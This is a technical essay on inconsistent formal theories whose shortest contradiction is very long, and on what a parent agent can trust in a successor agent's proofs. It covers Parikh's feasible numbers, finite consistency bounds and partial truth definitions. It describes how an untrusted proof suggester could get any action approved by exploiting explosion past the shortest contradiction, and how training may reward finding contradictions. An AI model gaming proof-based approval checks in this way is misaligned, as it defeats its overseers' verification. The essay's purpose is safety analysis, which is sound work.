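Carbone concludes that Parikh's bound is essentially optimal. No fixed number of exponentials is enough, because the tower must get taller as the proofs it has to withstand get longer. Dragalin proved a similar bound that also counts the purely arithmetical steps in the proof, and Carbone leaves open whether that bound is optimal. For a successor limited to 10^96 symbols, Parikh's estimate shows that a tower of 10^192 twos is tall enough. Parikh's own θ has about 10^301 twos, far more than this requires.

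Another of Carbone's constructions shows that a parent can't assume its successor is safe just because the successor rarely uses the suspicious axioms. A 107-line proof that 2^(2^1024) is feasible uses the axiom for multiplication only once and the axiom for x + 1 only twice. The one use of the multiplication axiom gives the lemma "for every x, F(x) implies F(x^2)". Applying this lemma twice gives the same statement for x^4, applying that one twice gives it for x^16, and so on for ten rounds. Limiting how often a proof uses the axioms about F therefore can't keep it from reaching θ, because a general lemma proved with one use of an axiom can be applied to any number of cases.

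Carbone traces this power to cycles. In a graph that follows each occurrence of a formula through a proof, reusing such a lemma creates a cycle, a path that returns to its starting point. A proof without cycles needs at least some fixed multiple of log log m lines to show that m is feasible. If the successor never wrote a proof with a cycle, θ could be only a few exponentials high, but the successor would lose most of the benefit of lemmas.

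The false axiom can even help to prove truths. Suppose the theory has a short proof of F(a) for some large number a. Since θ is not feasible and every number below a feasible number is feasible, θ cannot be less than a. It cannot equal a either, so a < θ. This inequality is true, and the proof does not use the size of θ. Carbone notes that one cannot in general extract a PA proof from a short proof of this sort, and suggests that Parikh's theory may have much shorter proofs of some truths than PA does. If so, a successor would gain from reasoning in an inconsistent theory.

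### Sazonov's objection

Sazonov objects that Parikh's theory does not describe feasible numbers as people understand them. Nobody can count to 2^1000, so "not F(2^1000)" ought to be an acceptable axiom. In Parikh's theory, this axiom leads to a contradiction almost at once, because 2^1000 is a product of a thousand twos. Sazonov recalls that in a 1995 conversation, Parikh agreed that the lower limit was true but could consistently postulate only the higher one.

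Sazonov's own theory, which allows only normal proofs with short terms, drops multiplication. Its main axiom is that log log y, with both logarithms rounded down, is less than 10 for every y, or equivalently that every number is below 2^1024.

Sazonov (2006) explains in *Paraconsistent System* how the two approaches protect against contradictions: Parikh leaves logic unchanged and measures the length of the proof, while Sazonov restricts the cut rule and measures the longest term. Sazonov's objection about the meaning of "feasible" seems right, but it does not weaken Parikh's example for the parent question. That question is whether an inconsistent theory with ordinary logic can be free of short contradictions, and F need not mean anything in particular for the example to answer it.

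### A false axiom for any chosen length

A different construction needs no new predicate and works for any length n. Let S be a consistent theory with enough arithmetic, such as PA. Gödel's method of self-reference gives a sentence d(n) that S proves equivalent to "S has no proof of d(n) with at most n symbols". Pudlák describes how logicians use d(n) to show that finite consistency statements have no very short proofs. The same sentence also yields an inconsistent theory with a contradiction of roughly the desired length.

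1. Suppose S had a proof of d(n) with at most n symbols. S could verify that this string is such a proof, and so would also prove not-d(n). Since S is consistent, there is no such proof, which means that d(n) is true.
2. d(n) is a claim about finitely many strings, so S can prove it by examining each of them. S therefore proves d(n), but only with proofs longer than n symbols.
3. S + not-d(n) is therefore inconsistent. As with S + not-B earlier, one can convert any contradiction in it into a proof of d(n) in S, so the contradiction cannot be much shorter than n. (The conversion, known as the deduction theorem, puts "not-d(n) implies" in front of each line and adds a few steps per line.)

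Take n = 10^100. The only part of the false axiom that depends on n is the numeral, which has 333 binary digits. The rest is a fixed description of what counts as a proof in S. Suppose the whole axiom has 100,000 symbols when written out in full. The conversion adds a few copies of the axiom to each line of a proof, so it might make the proof a million times longer. The shortest contradiction in S + not-d(10^100) then has more than about 10^94 symbols. Starting with n = 10^106 instead would raise the bound back to about 10^100 and make the numeral 20 binary digits longer.

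In one respect this theory is worse than Parikh's. Short proofs in Parikh's theory lead to nothing false about numbers, provided that PA is sound, but S + not-d(n) has a false sentence of arithmetic as an axiom. An agent that uses S + not-d(n) falsely believes that S has a proof of d(n) with at most 10^100 symbols. The agent could search for that proof for as long as it exists and find neither the proof nor a contradiction.

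### How one true axiom can bring the contradiction within reach

S + not-d(n) has a long contradiction, but adding the axiom Con(S), which states that S is consistent, produces a short one. Con(S) is true, and S + Con(S) is itself consistent.

S can carry out the argument in step 1 for all lengths at once, which proves that, for every x, if S is consistent then d(x). With Con(S) as an axiom, it follows that d(x) holds for every x. Substituting n for x gives d(n), which contradicts not-d(n). The general argument takes a fixed number of symbols, and the substitution adds only a few copies of the numeral for n, so the length of the contradiction is a constant plus something on the order of log n.

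For n = 10^100, the shortest contradiction thus falls from more than about 10^94 symbols to a formal version of a half-page argument plus some copies of a numeral with 333 binary digits. Choosing a larger n does not help. With n = 10^1,000,000, the numeral has about 3.3 million binary digits, and the contradiction grows by a small multiple of that. Since the false axiom contains the numeral, any agent with enough memory to use the axiom comfortably can probably write the contradiction too.

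Con(S) is also one of the first axioms a successor would want to add. An agent that relies on S presumably believes that S is consistent, and Con(S) lets it prove things that S cannot. The parent believes Con(S) too, since its reason for thinking that S + not-d(n) has no short contradiction is the argument above, which assumes that S is consistent. If the parent passes this assumption on to the successor as an axiom, the guarantee fails.

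The reflection principle that the parent originally wanted has the same effect. S can prove in about log n symbols that d(n) is provable in S, although every proof of d(n) itself takes more than n symbols. The short proof has two cases: if d(n) is false, then by definition S has a proof of it, and if d(n) is true, S can prove it by checking every string. (Buss reports that Parikh's 1971 paper also gives sentences of this kind, and that the gap between the two lengths can be as large as any primitive recursive function.) If we add the single true axiom "if S proves d(n), then d(n)" to S + not-d(n), the short proof gives d(n), which contradicts not-d(n). An agent that reasons in S + not-d(n) is therefore safe only as long as it doesn't trust S's proofs of d(n).

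The same thing can happen when two agents share their results. Suppose one agent reasons in S + not-d(10^100) and another in S + Con(S). The first theory has no contradiction that its agent could reach, and the second has none at all if S is sound. The second agent then sends the first its theorem "for every x, d(x)". If the first agent accepts theorems without further checks, it can substitute 10^100 for x, derive a contradiction in a couple of lines, and justify any act. The second agent would have the same problem if it accepted not-d(10^100) from the first. Two theories that each have no short contradiction may have one when combined, so the parent needs a bound for the theory containing every axiom that its successor might adopt or accept from others.

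Parikh's theory does better here. The argument for his bound used only the truth of the axioms that don't mention F, so the bound of 2^500 symbols still holds if we add more truths about numbers, including Con(PA). A successor that reasons in this theory could therefore keep learning arithmetic indefinitely.

It could still ruin the theory by learning something about F. One way is to apply induction to F, which an agent might well do if it considers induction valid for every property it can express. Another is to add the axiom "F(x) implies F(2^x)". Let G(x) mean that a tower of x twos is feasible. With the new axiom, G(x) implies G(x + 1), and the doubling trick then proves G(2^1000) in a few hundred lines at most. But G(2^1000) is F(θ), which the theory denies. Closure under exponentiation looks like a natural next step after closure under addition and multiplication, and the successor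 could not have found a reason beforehand to avoid it.

### Whether anyone knows a natural example

Logicians built both theories around a falsehood they had chosen in advance. A more worrying case for the parent would be a theory that people find plausible and useful but that happens to have a distant contradiction.

Joe Shipman has asked for such a theory several times on the Foundations of Mathematics mailing list. In *Examples of paraconsistent systems*, Shipman (2019) wanted a system that covers some part of mathematics and is known to be inconsistent, but has no known contradiction of feasible length. He said he could build an artificial one from a game with digits. A position consists of a base and a row of digits, and each move either subtracts 1 from the number or raises the base. A row of zeros counts as a contradiction, and reaching one can take a number of moves that grows as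 fast as the Ackermann function, which eventually outgrows every primitive recursive function. But the positions in this game have no meaning, and Shipman wanted a system whose sentences have a clear meaning, with the easily proved ones true and with some false ones whose only known proofs are infeasibly long. Parikh's theory comes close to this, although its F is hardly a part of ordinary mathematics.

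In *Infeasible inconsistency*, Shipman (2020) asked more precisely for an interesting example of a consistent system that proves not-P, but only by an infeasibly long proof. Adding P should also be worthwhile, meaning that there are sentences Q that have a feasible proof from P but none without it, and whose negations the system does not prove.

If PA is sound, it already provides an example in the literal sense. Let P be not-d(10^100) and let Q be "PA is inconsistent". PA refutes P, but only by an infeasibly long proof. It has a short proof that P implies Q, by the argument that collapsed the theory above, and it proves neither Q nor its negation. But by adding P the agent gains a false belief about PA, so the example is not interesting in Shipman's sense.

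Tennant (2020) gave the most direct reply, proposing ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, as the system. P would be a large-cardinal axiom, which asserts that infinite sets of some enormous size exist, and Q would be the consistency of ZFC. Many such axioms imply that ZFC is consistent, which ZFC cannot prove if it is consistent. Tennant asked what argument anyone could give against the possibility that a large-cardinal axiom contradicts ZFC, without our knowing it, through an infeasibly long proof. He did not claim that any of these axioms does contradict ZFC.

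Vladik Kreinovich offered a partial answer, based on a 2017 paper with Olga Kosheleva. For many statements s of set theory, one can add all the arithmetical consequences of s and all those of not-s to arithmetic without contradiction. Shipman generalised this to any class of sentences closed under "and", provided that s is independent of the theory and not equivalent to a member of the class. If some consequence q of s in the class contradicted some consequence of not-s, then q would rule out not-s, so s and q would be equivalent, contrary to the assumption. Shipman thought the same method would probably turn a refutable but feasibly consistent s into a feasibly consistent extension of the theory. The method helps little with large cardinals, because denying that they exist has no new consequences for arithmetic.

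Harvey Friedman presented another candidate in a 2006 discussion on the same list, an inconsistent system that, in his words, behaves normally for "proofs of any reasonable size". Mannucci (2006), in *Paraconsistent System*, took this as a sign that such theories could be much more common than Parikh's original example suggested. In 2020, Shipman was still concerned about the lack of interesting examples. He doubted that paraconsistent logic, which blocks explosion so that people can reason safely with contradictions, was worth much without a system of this kind to apply it to.

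This lack of examples is weak evidence that natural theories have no distant contradictions. If a large-cardinal axiom contradicted ZFC in the way Tennant describes, mathematicians could use it for centuries and see only its useful consequences. They would discover the inconsistency only if someone found a short argument *about* the theory, as logicians have for Parikh's theory and for S + not-d(n), and such an argument need not exist. A parent whose successor reasons with a large-cardinal axiom may already be relying on an inconsistent theory.

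## Checking which of the successor's conclusions survive

Such a parent can still learn a good deal from its successor's proofs. An inconsistent theory proves falsehoods, but many kinds of falsehood quickly lead to a contradiction. If T has no short contradiction, it has no short proof of such a falsehood either. A conclusion's reliability therefore depends on how hard it would be to refute if it were false.

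### Universal claims

Many sentences an agent cares about involve a mechanical check on a number x, which may stand for a step of a plan, a moment in time or a string of text. A universal claim, such as "no step of this plan exceeds the power limit," is true if every x passes the check. An existential claim, such as "the plan will reach its goal at some time," is true if at least one x passes. A single x that fails the check refutes a universal claim, but no number of failures refutes an existential claim with no limit on x.

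Suppose T proves in k symbols that every x passes a check, but some number m fails it.

1. T can prove that m fails by writing out the check line by line. Let q be the number of symbols this takes.
2. Substituting m for x in the universal claim gives a proof that m passes.
3. Together these give a contradiction of about k + q symbols. The substitution and the last step add only a few copies of the claim and of the numeral for m.

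So if c(T) is greater than k + q plus this small extra, no such m exists. T needs enough arithmetic to carry out the check, but it does not have to be consistent.

Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* uses the same argument without counting symbols. If T is consistent, all its universal theorems are true. Consistency is therefore enough for a successor with a goal like "do not destroy the world", provided a machine could work out from the successor's model whether the world still exists at any given time.

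Suppose the shortest contradiction in T has length c(T) of at least 10^12 symbols. Suppose also that the successor has proved in T, using 10^8 symbols, that no step of its plan breaks a safety constraint, and that any violation could be proved in T within 10^10 symbols. If the plan contained a violation, combining the two proofs would give a contradiction of about 1.01 × 10^10 symbols, roughly a hundredth of the minimum length. The plan therefore contains no violation, and we can conclude this without running the check or knowing which step to look at.

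Now suppose that verifying a violation takes 10^13 symbols. A violation would still give a contradiction, but it would be about 10^13 symbols long, and T may well have contradictions of that length. The plan may be safe or may break the constraint at the first step, and the successor's proof is equally short either way.

Differences of this size arise easily. If a machine has 10,000 bits of memory and the proof writes out the whole memory after each step, the proof for a million-step check has about 10^10 symbols, and the proof for a billion-step check has about 10^13.

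A claim about an unlimited future can survive in part. Suppose the successor proves, again in 10^8 symbols, that it will *never* break the constraint, and that simulating each moment takes 10^6 symbols. Verifying a violation at moment t then takes t × 10^6 symbols. If c(T) is 10^12, the proof rules out violations in roughly the first 999,900 moments, but not in later ones.

The parent should therefore choose n large enough to cover the successor's proofs plus the longest verification it wants to rely on. It doesn't need to add up the lengths of verifications for different theorems, because a single counterexample is enough for a contradiction. If the successor can write at most 10^96 symbols, choosing n = 10^100 leaves almost all of n for verification. However, q is the number of symbols needed to deduce a violation from the successor's model, which may take far more work than observing the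 violation. If the model is so detailed that the deduction would take more than n symbols, the successor could visibly break the constraint even though T has no contradiction shorter than n.

### Comparing two actions

Universal claims cover more than safety constraints. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes an agent that has a fallback action, such as doing nothing. A program called the suggester proposes another action and a proof that its expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent takes the proposed action only if the proof is valid, so it does not have to trust the suggester.

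"At least as high" concerns the whole future, but Fallenstein and Soares show that it is equivalent to a universal claim under certain conditions. The utility at each time step must be computable and lie between 0 and 1, and later steps must count for less, so that the weights have a finite, computable sum. A counterexample is then a time by which the fallback has already accumulated more utility than the proposed action would in total, even if the action received the maximum from then on.

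Suppose the steps have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the proposed action earns nothing in the first three. The remaining weights add up to 1/8, so the action cannot earn more than that. If the fallback earns the full 1/2 at the first step, it is certainly better.

A smaller shortfall takes longer to show up. With these weights, any shortfall of more than a millionth is certain to show within 21 steps. If the weights fall by only 0.1 percent per step, and again add up to 1, a shortfall of that size can take about 14,500 steps to show. If c(T) is large enough to cover a simulation of both actions over that many steps, a short proof in T guarantees that the proposed action is at most a millionth worse than the fallback, even if T is inconsistent. An agent could reasonably accept a loss of that size.

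### Claims that the goal will be reached

Even a consistent theory can prove false existential claims. One example is PA with the added axiom "PA is inconsistent". If PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so adding this axiom does not produce a contradiction. But the new theory is unsound, because it proves in one line the false claim that some number codes a proof of 0=1 in PA. It can also prove, for each particular number, that this number does not code such a proof. These results never contradict the axiom, because there are always larger numbers left to check. An agent that reasons in this theory could search forever for a contradiction in PA, certain of finding one.

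Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that makes a similar mistake about its own future. It wants a button to be pressed but does not care when. It reasons that if it waits, at the next step it will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will be pressed. It concludes that the button will be pressed either way, so it waits. It reasons the same way at every step, so it never presses the button. They call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that reasons in ZFC avoids it because of the Löbian obstacle. Such an agent cannot conclude that the button will be pressed just because its later self will have proved it, so it presses the button now.

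The paradox does not depend on the details of formal logic. Paul Christiano and colleagues designed a system that avoids the Löbian obstacle by using probabilities instead of proofs, and Fallenstein and Soares report that it procrastinates in almost the same way.

A deadline solves the problem if the simulation is short enough. If the claim "The agent will press the button within 1,000 steps" is false, a proof in T can refute it by simulating all 1,000 steps. At 10^6 symbols per step, this takes 10^9 symbols, so if c(T) is 10^12, a short proof of the claim guarantees that it is true.

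### Plans that exist but that nobody has found

Setting a limit helps much less when the claim is about a search. Suppose the successor proves, by some general argument, that at least one plan of at most 200 bits passes a certain check. If this is false, the obvious refutation in T tries all of the roughly 3 × 10^60 possible plans. Unless T has a far shorter refutation, a c(T) of 10^12 doesn't guarantee that the claim is true.

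If the successor finds the plan, it can run the check, and nobody has to trust the general argument. But it may have to act before it finds the plan, for example by using most of its resources on the search. To approve that action, the parent needs to know that such a claim is true whenever T has a short proof of it.

Pudlák calls this kind of guarantee a finite reflection principle. It covers properties A(x) of the form "some y passes a quick check together with x", where the length of y is at most a fixed power of the length of x. For one such property, the principle with limit n states:

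> For every x and every u of length at most n, if u is a proof of A(x) in T, then A(x).

Pudlák also gives, for each n, a single sentence that covers all properties of this form, though it needs a somewhat larger limit.

If A is the sentence 0=1, the principle amounts to Con_T(n), so finite reflection is at least as strong as finite consistency. The theory S + not-d(n) shows that it can be much stronger. With n = 10^100, the false axiom of this theory states that S has a proof of d(10^100) with at most 10^100 symbols. Let A(x) be the property that if m is the tenth power of the number of binary digits of x, then S has a proof of d(m) with at most m symbols. For an x with 10^10 digits, m is 10^100, so the theory can derive the false sentence A(x) from its axiom once it has counted the digits. Even if this derivation took 10^30 symbols, it would be far shorter than the shortest contradiction,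 which has more than about 10^94. Reflection therefore fails at 10^30, although the theory satisfies finite consistency up to about 10^94.

The parent can trust Parikh's theory much further, because PA also proves any sentence without F that has a short enough proof in that theory. So if PA is sound, such a sentence is true, whether it is universal, existential or more complicated. A parent could rely on a short enough proof that the goal will be reached, as long as the sentence it proves is purely arithmetical.

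Claims that do mention F can be true but useless. Suppose the successor proves that it will reach the goal after a feasible number of steps. Since θ is not feasible, the successor will reach the goal before step θ. The parent can trust this conclusion because it does not mention F, but θ is a tower of 2^1000 twos, so the deadline is too distant to help with planning.

Mannucci compares a theory with a distant contradiction to a surface that looks smooth except at one singular point. The comparison suits Parikh's theory but not S + not-d(n), which looks just as smooth even though one of its axioms is itself a false statement about numbers.

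The finite reflection principle would also let the parent bring the successor's results into its own theory. Suppose T proves that every x has a property of the kind the principle covers, and that the parent can construct proofs of the principle for T in time polynomial in n. By a result of Pudlák's, it can then prove the property for any particular number in time polynomial in the number of digits. (Pudlák conjectures that for some theories T, no such short proofs of the principle exist.)

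### What happens past the shortest contradiction

At proof lengths just above c(T), T proves by explosion that any given action is at least as good as doing nothing. These proofs are almost the same length for good and bad actions.

This removes the main advantage of the agent with a suggester. Checking the proofs was supposed to make it safe to use a suggester that nobody trusts. Once the suggester can write proofs longer than c(T), it can get any action approved, and the agent is only as safe as the suggester.

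Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose theory includes the reflection principle for that same theory. By Löb's theorem, this theory proves that every action is at least as good as the agent's safe fallback.

An agent that tried proofs in order of length would find short, genuine proofs first. If a good action has a proof of 10^8 symbols, the agent acts on it and stops searching long before it reaches the contradiction. The danger is greatest with hard problems, where no action has a short proof. An agent that keeps searching until it can justify some action would eventually pass c(T) and find a justification for whatever action it was considering.

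A better search may make the problem worse. Training the suggester to find proofs rewards it for finding a contradiction, because one contradiction yields a proof for every action. Once the agent has stored 0=1 as a lemma, it can justify any action in a few lines, even on problems it used to solve correctly.

The parent could build a limit on proof length into the successor. The successor would record, for each lemma, the total length of everything the lemma depends on. It would take the fallback action whenever a proof, with all its lemmas written out in full, exceeded the limit. If the limit is a little under half of c(T), no approved proof can use explosion and no two approved proofs can contradict each other. The parent would then need a bound for each decision instead of one for the successor's lifetime. To rely on universal claims as well, the parent would have to lower the limit to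 allow for the added length of verification. The successor would lose only solutions whose proofs are extremely long.

### Whether a logic without explosion would help

Another possible safeguard is to switch to a paraconsistent logic, which blocks explosion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inconsistent Mathematics* explains that such a logic has to give up disjunctive syllogism, the inference from "A or B" and "not A" to B, which is the last step of the argument for explosion. Some paraconsistent logics allow a sentence to be both true and false. If A is both, then "A or B" and "not A" are true even if B is only false.

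The best result of this kind for the parent concerns R#, an arithmetic that Robert Meyer developed in the 1970s. R# has the axioms of PA but a weaker logic. Meyer showed by elementary means that even if R# contains contradictions, they cannot affect numerical calculations.

We can interpret numbers as hours on a clock. An equation between two numbers that fall on the same hour counts as both true and false, and an equation between numbers on different hours counts as only false. Every theorem of R# is true on every such clock, though it may also be false. On a clock with two hours, all odd numbers fall on one hour and all even numbers on the other, so 7 = 12 is only false and R# does not prove it. This rules out proofs of any length, which Con_T(n) cannot do.

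This approach loses some ordinary mathematics. Meyer hoped that R# would contain all of PA, but it does not. Set theory has a similar problem. Weir (2013), in *Inconsistent Systems*, says that one can certainly find a non-classical logic in which naive set theory does not prove everything, but that it is much harder to find one that does not cripple standard mathematics. Even simple planning may suffer. If "A implies B" means "not A, or B", then inferring B from A uses disjunctive syllogism. An agent that knows it will do b, and has proved in this sense that b implies G, could not conclude G. It would need some other kind of implication.

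The parent would also lose the argument that made universal claims reliable. In ordinary logic, if T has no short contradiction, it can't have both a short proof that no step of a plan breaks a constraint and a short proof that step 17 breaks it. A paraconsistent theory can have both proofs, and the successor would still have to decide whether to carry out the plan.

This problem came up in the discussion of *Tiling Agents*, an Alignment Forum post that proposes agents with a paraconsistent logic. The proposal is attractive because Löb's theorem fails in the resulting theory, which can therefore state that its own theorems are true. One commenter pointed out that such an agent acts whenever it can prove that an action achieves the goal, and isn't designed to look for a proof of the opposite. The post's author agreed that the agent would be willing to take actions it could prove would fail,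 and thought it should act only if it had no such proof. The commenter suspected that this requirement would bring back the difficulties of ordinary logic, but the author thought it would not, because most of the theory is consistent. The commenter's worry seems justified for an agent with limited resources. Its search can rule out a proof of failure only up to the length it has covered, so it would again be relying on a bound on proof length.

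In 2004, Bryson Brown and Graham Priest proposed a different method called Chunk and Permeate. They divide inconsistent assumptions into consistent groups and let only selected conclusions pass from one group to another. They suggest that Newton's calculus worked this way, treating a tiny quantity as nonzero to divide by it and then as zero to drop it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that anyone who believes the conclusion should believe all the premises equally, so an argument from all of them together should eventually be possible.

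The harder problem for an agent is deciding which conclusions to accept. Accepting only true ones is not enough, because adding just the true theorem "for every x, d(x)" to S + not-d(10^100) creates a short contradiction.

Mannucci doubts that paraconsistent logics are enough for theories whose contradictions are out of reach. He would keep the ordinary rules and give each proof a degree of credibility that falls as the proof gets longer. This is closer to what the parent needs, but proof length alone is not a good measure. Two universal claims with proofs of 10^8 symbols deserve different degrees of trust if exposing a counterexample in T would take 10^10 symbols for one and 10^13 for the other.

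## Proving the bound inside the successor's own theory

All of this depends on a lower bound for c(T), which the parent has so far only assumed. T itself is the obvious theory in which to prove Con_T(n), especially if the parent and the successor reason in the same theory. T can prove any true Con_T(n) by checking every string, but *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (Freund and Pakhomov, 2017) points out that the number of strings to check grows exponentially with n. The parent therefore needs a much shorter proof, if one exists.

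### Why the proof cannot be very short

Friedman's lower bound of n^ε comes from an unpublished 1979 manuscript. *Goedel's Second* (Friedman 2017) improves the argument. The improved version uses the sentence d(m) from the artificial theories above. T proves that d(m) is equivalent to "T has no proof of d(m) with at most m symbols". Let h(m) be the number of symbols needed to verify in T a T-proof of m symbols.

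1. Suppose T has a proof of d(m) with at most m symbols. T can then prove in h(m) symbols that this proof exists, which contradicts d(m). So T has a contradiction of about m + h(m) symbols.
2. Let n be slightly larger than m + h(m). T can carry out step 1 in general terms, without writing out any proof of d(m). This gives a short proof in T that Con_T(n) implies d(m).
3. If T also had a proof of Con_T(n) with clearly fewer than m symbols, the two proofs together would give a proof of d(m) with at most m symbols.
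4. By step 1, T would then have a contradiction of at most n symbols. If it has none, every proof of Con_T(n) in T must have roughly m symbols or more.

The strength of the bound depends on h. In 1979 Friedman took h(m) to be about m^2 and used it twice, which gave a lower bound of n^(1/4). The newer argument uses it once and gives n^(1/2). Friedman now thinks h(m) is much closer to m than to m^2, which would bring the bound close to n.

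Pudlák had already proved a bound of that kind in 1987. He showed that the proof needs at least n/(log n)^2 symbols, up to a constant factor, in proof systems with Rosser's C-rule. The rule allows one to name an x with property A after proving that such an x exists, and then reason about it. Pudlák says that the rule apparently shortens some proofs, though he could not prove this. The weaker bound n^ε does not require the rule, and it holds for PA, for the set theory ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice) and for nearly any other consistent theory that an agent might use.

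Friedman's argument doesn't require T to be consistent, only that it has no contradiction of at most n symbols. The bound therefore also applies to an inconsistent theory as long as n is below c(T). It fails above c(T), because T can then prove Con_T(n) by explosion in little more than c(T) symbols, however large n is. For example, if c(T) is 10^6, T proves the false sentence Con_T(10^100) in little more than 10^6 symbols.

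A proof of Con_T(n) that is too short therefore shows that T has a contradiction of at most n symbols. The parent can't use this as a practical test, because finding such a proof is likely to be about as hard as finding the contradiction.

### Partial truth definitions

Friedman also asked whether T has proofs of Con_T(n) whose length is polynomial in n. Pudlák showed in 1986 that many theories do, although, as he remarks, the analogy with Gödel's theorem would lead one to expect the opposite.

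His method adapts the usual informal argument for consistency: the axioms are true, the rules preserve truth, and 0=1 is not true, so there is no proof of 0=1. T cannot express this argument in full. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula in the language of a consistent T defines truth for all sentences of that language. But a proof of at most n symbols contains only formulas of at most n symbols, and T can define truth for those.

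The depth of a formula is the number of layers of "not", "and", "for every x" and so on around its innermost parts. A plain equation has depth 0.

1. Every formula in a proof of at most n symbols has depth at most n.
2. Let Tr_0 be a formula that defines truth for formulas of depth 0. Each further formula Tr_(k+1) defines truth for one more layer in terms of Tr_k. For instance, "A implies B" is true if A is not true or B is true. Solovay's method of rewriting, which kept the formulas in the doubling trick short, does the same for Tr_n.
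3. For each axiom A, T proves that A is equivalent to "A is true", with truth defined by Tr_n. Since A is an axiom, T proves that A is true.
4. T proves that the rules preserve truth. If "A implies B" and A are both true, for example, then B is true by the definition in line 2.
5. Let V(x) stand for "in every proof of at most x symbols with formulas of depth at most n, all the formulas are true". T proves V(0), and by lines 3 and 4 it proves that V(x) implies V(x + 1). Applying this n times gives V(n).
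6. T proves that 0=1 is not true. Hence no proof of at most n symbols ends in 0=1, which is what Con_T(n) asserts.

Each of these steps takes a number of symbols polynomial in n, so the whole proof does too. This does not conflict with Gödel's second theorem, because the proof for each n uses a different formula, Tr_n, and no single truth definition combines these proofs into a proof of Con(T).

Pudlák's 1986 result covers every sequential theory with finitely many axioms. A theory is sequential, roughly, if it can code any finite list of its objects. Even very weak theories of arithmetic are sequential. The result also covers PA and ZF, although they have infinitely many axioms. In PA, line 3 must handle every induction axiom up to depth n at once. PA can do this because Tr_n is a formula of arithmetic, so PA has an induction axiom for it.

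Theories with less orderly axioms may be an exception. At Pakhomov's suggestion, Pudlák considered adding to a theory an axiom for each string stating that the string is not a proof of a contradiction in some much stronger theory. If a conjecture of Pudlák's about stronger theories is right, some of these theories have no polynomial-length proofs of their own finite consistency statements.

In 1987 Pudlák reduced the length to a constant times n for finitely axiomatised sequential theories with the C-rule. One can convert a contradiction of n symbols into one whose formulas have depth at most about √n, so the truth definition only has to cover formulas up to that depth. Proving the necessary facts about truth up to depth d takes about d^2 symbols, which is about n when d is √n. Line 5 is even shorter, because the doubling trick reaches V(n) in about (log n)^2 symbols instead of n separate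 steps. For these theories, the upper and lower bounds differ only by a constant factor and a factor of (log n)^2.

### What the proof costs

The theorems do not give the size of the constant. Friedman tried to obtain actual numbers in 1979 and still considers this important future work, at least for proof systems that resemble real mathematical practice. The table assumes a constant of 100 and a computer that checks 10^9 symbols a second.

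| n | Strings to check one by one | Symbols in a proof by partial truth definitions | Time to check that proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | about 10^301,030 | 10^8 | 0.1 seconds |
| 10^9 | about 10^301,000,000 | 10^11 | under 2 minutes |
| 10^12 | about 10^301,000,000,000 | 10^14 | about 28 hours |

Partial truth definitions make an otherwise impossible task manageable, at least for these values of n. But each proof is a hundred times longer than the longest contradiction it rules out. An agent that will write 10^12 symbols in its lifetime can't write the 10^14 symbols needed to prove Con_T(10^12). A parent that can write 10^15 symbols could prove Con_T(10^13), but that is enough only for a successor that writes at most a hundredth as much.

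A better construction could not shorten the proof much. At n = 10^96, the limit based on all the energy in the visible universe, Pudlák's lower bound on the proof's length is about 10^91 symbols, ignoring the constant. Because the length grows with n itself, not with its number of digits, a parent that works in T cannot prove a bound large enough to make forecasts of the successor's computing power unnecessary.

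The parent can establish that T proves Con_T(10^96) without writing the proof out. The proof follows a fixed recipe, and according to *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories*, the weak theory S^1_2 proves that for finitely axiomatised sequential theories the recipe works for every n. The parent can therefore use a fixed argument and a few copies of a numeral with 319 binary digits. But the parent needs to know that Con_T(10^96) is *true*, and inferring this from its provability in T requires a reflection principle for T, so the parent still faces the Löbian obstacle.

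### The same proof in an inconsistent theory

The recipe also works when T is inconsistent. None of the six steps uses the consistency of T. Line 3 proves that an axiom is true by using that same axiom, so the step works just as well if the axiom is false.

A good example is the theory from the doubling trick, whose shortest contradiction has at most tens of thousands of symbols. Let T be this theory with finitely many added axioms for coding lists, which make it sequential. In line 3, T proves that "2^1000 is not feasible" is true, because this is one of its axioms. The other steps are the same as before. With the constant from the table, T proves Con_T(10^6) in 10^8 symbols, although this sentence is false.

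Explosion would prove the same sentence in far fewer symbols, but anyone who read that proof would see the contradiction. The proof by partial truth definitions contains no contradiction, a proof checker would accept every line, and its structure would be the same as that of a proof of a true finite consistency statement in a consistent theory.

So the parent learns nothing about c(T) from seeing the proof. An observation is evidence for a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. The parent knows in advance that the recipe will produce a proof of Con_T(n), whether c(T) is above or below n. If it was 60 percent confident in Con_T(n) before it started, it should still be 60 percent confident after checking all 100n symbols. Pudlák makes the same point about consistency proofs in general, writing that a proof of consistency in a theory that we don't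 already believe to be consistent "would be useless". He considers the important consequence of Gödel's theorem to be that no theory can prove the consistency of all other consistent theories.

The earlier result about universal claims does not get around this. Con_T(n) is a universal claim, since it says that no string of at most n symbols is a contradiction. A proof of such a claim is reliable if T has no contradiction up to the combined length of the proof and the verification of a counterexample. To rely on a 10^14-symbol proof of Con_T(10^12), the parent would therefore have to assume that T has no contradiction of up to slightly more than 10^14 symbols, which already includes Con_T(10^12). A shorter proof would not help. The counterexample could be a contradiction of nearly 10^12 symbols, and verifying it in T takes at least that many symbols because the verification has to mention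 the whole string, so the parent would still have to assume more than the proof establishes.

### Whether a self-proof can still count

In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) argues that PA can prove its own consistency. He holds that the sentence Con(PA) is stronger than what logicians originally meant by consistency, because its "for every x" also covers the nonstandard numbers in some models of PA, which do not code real proofs. The original claim concerned only actual strings, and he represents it as an infinite series of sentences, one for each number g, stating that g does not code a proof of 0=1.

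Artemov proves the whole series with a pair that he calls a selector proof. The pair consists of a computable function that, given g, produces a PA-proof of the sentence for g, and a single PA-proof that this function always succeeds. Artemov builds the function with partial truth definitions, and thinks the result removes a perceived logical barrier to AI systems that verify themselves.

He also replies to the objection that an inconsistent theory would prove the same thing. In his view, a consistency proof is first of all an ordinary mathematical argument, and that argument fails if T is inconsistent. Formalising it in T only shows that it uses no assumptions from outside T. The selector proof is also a finite object that anyone can check, so people no longer have to trust infinitely many derivations one by one.

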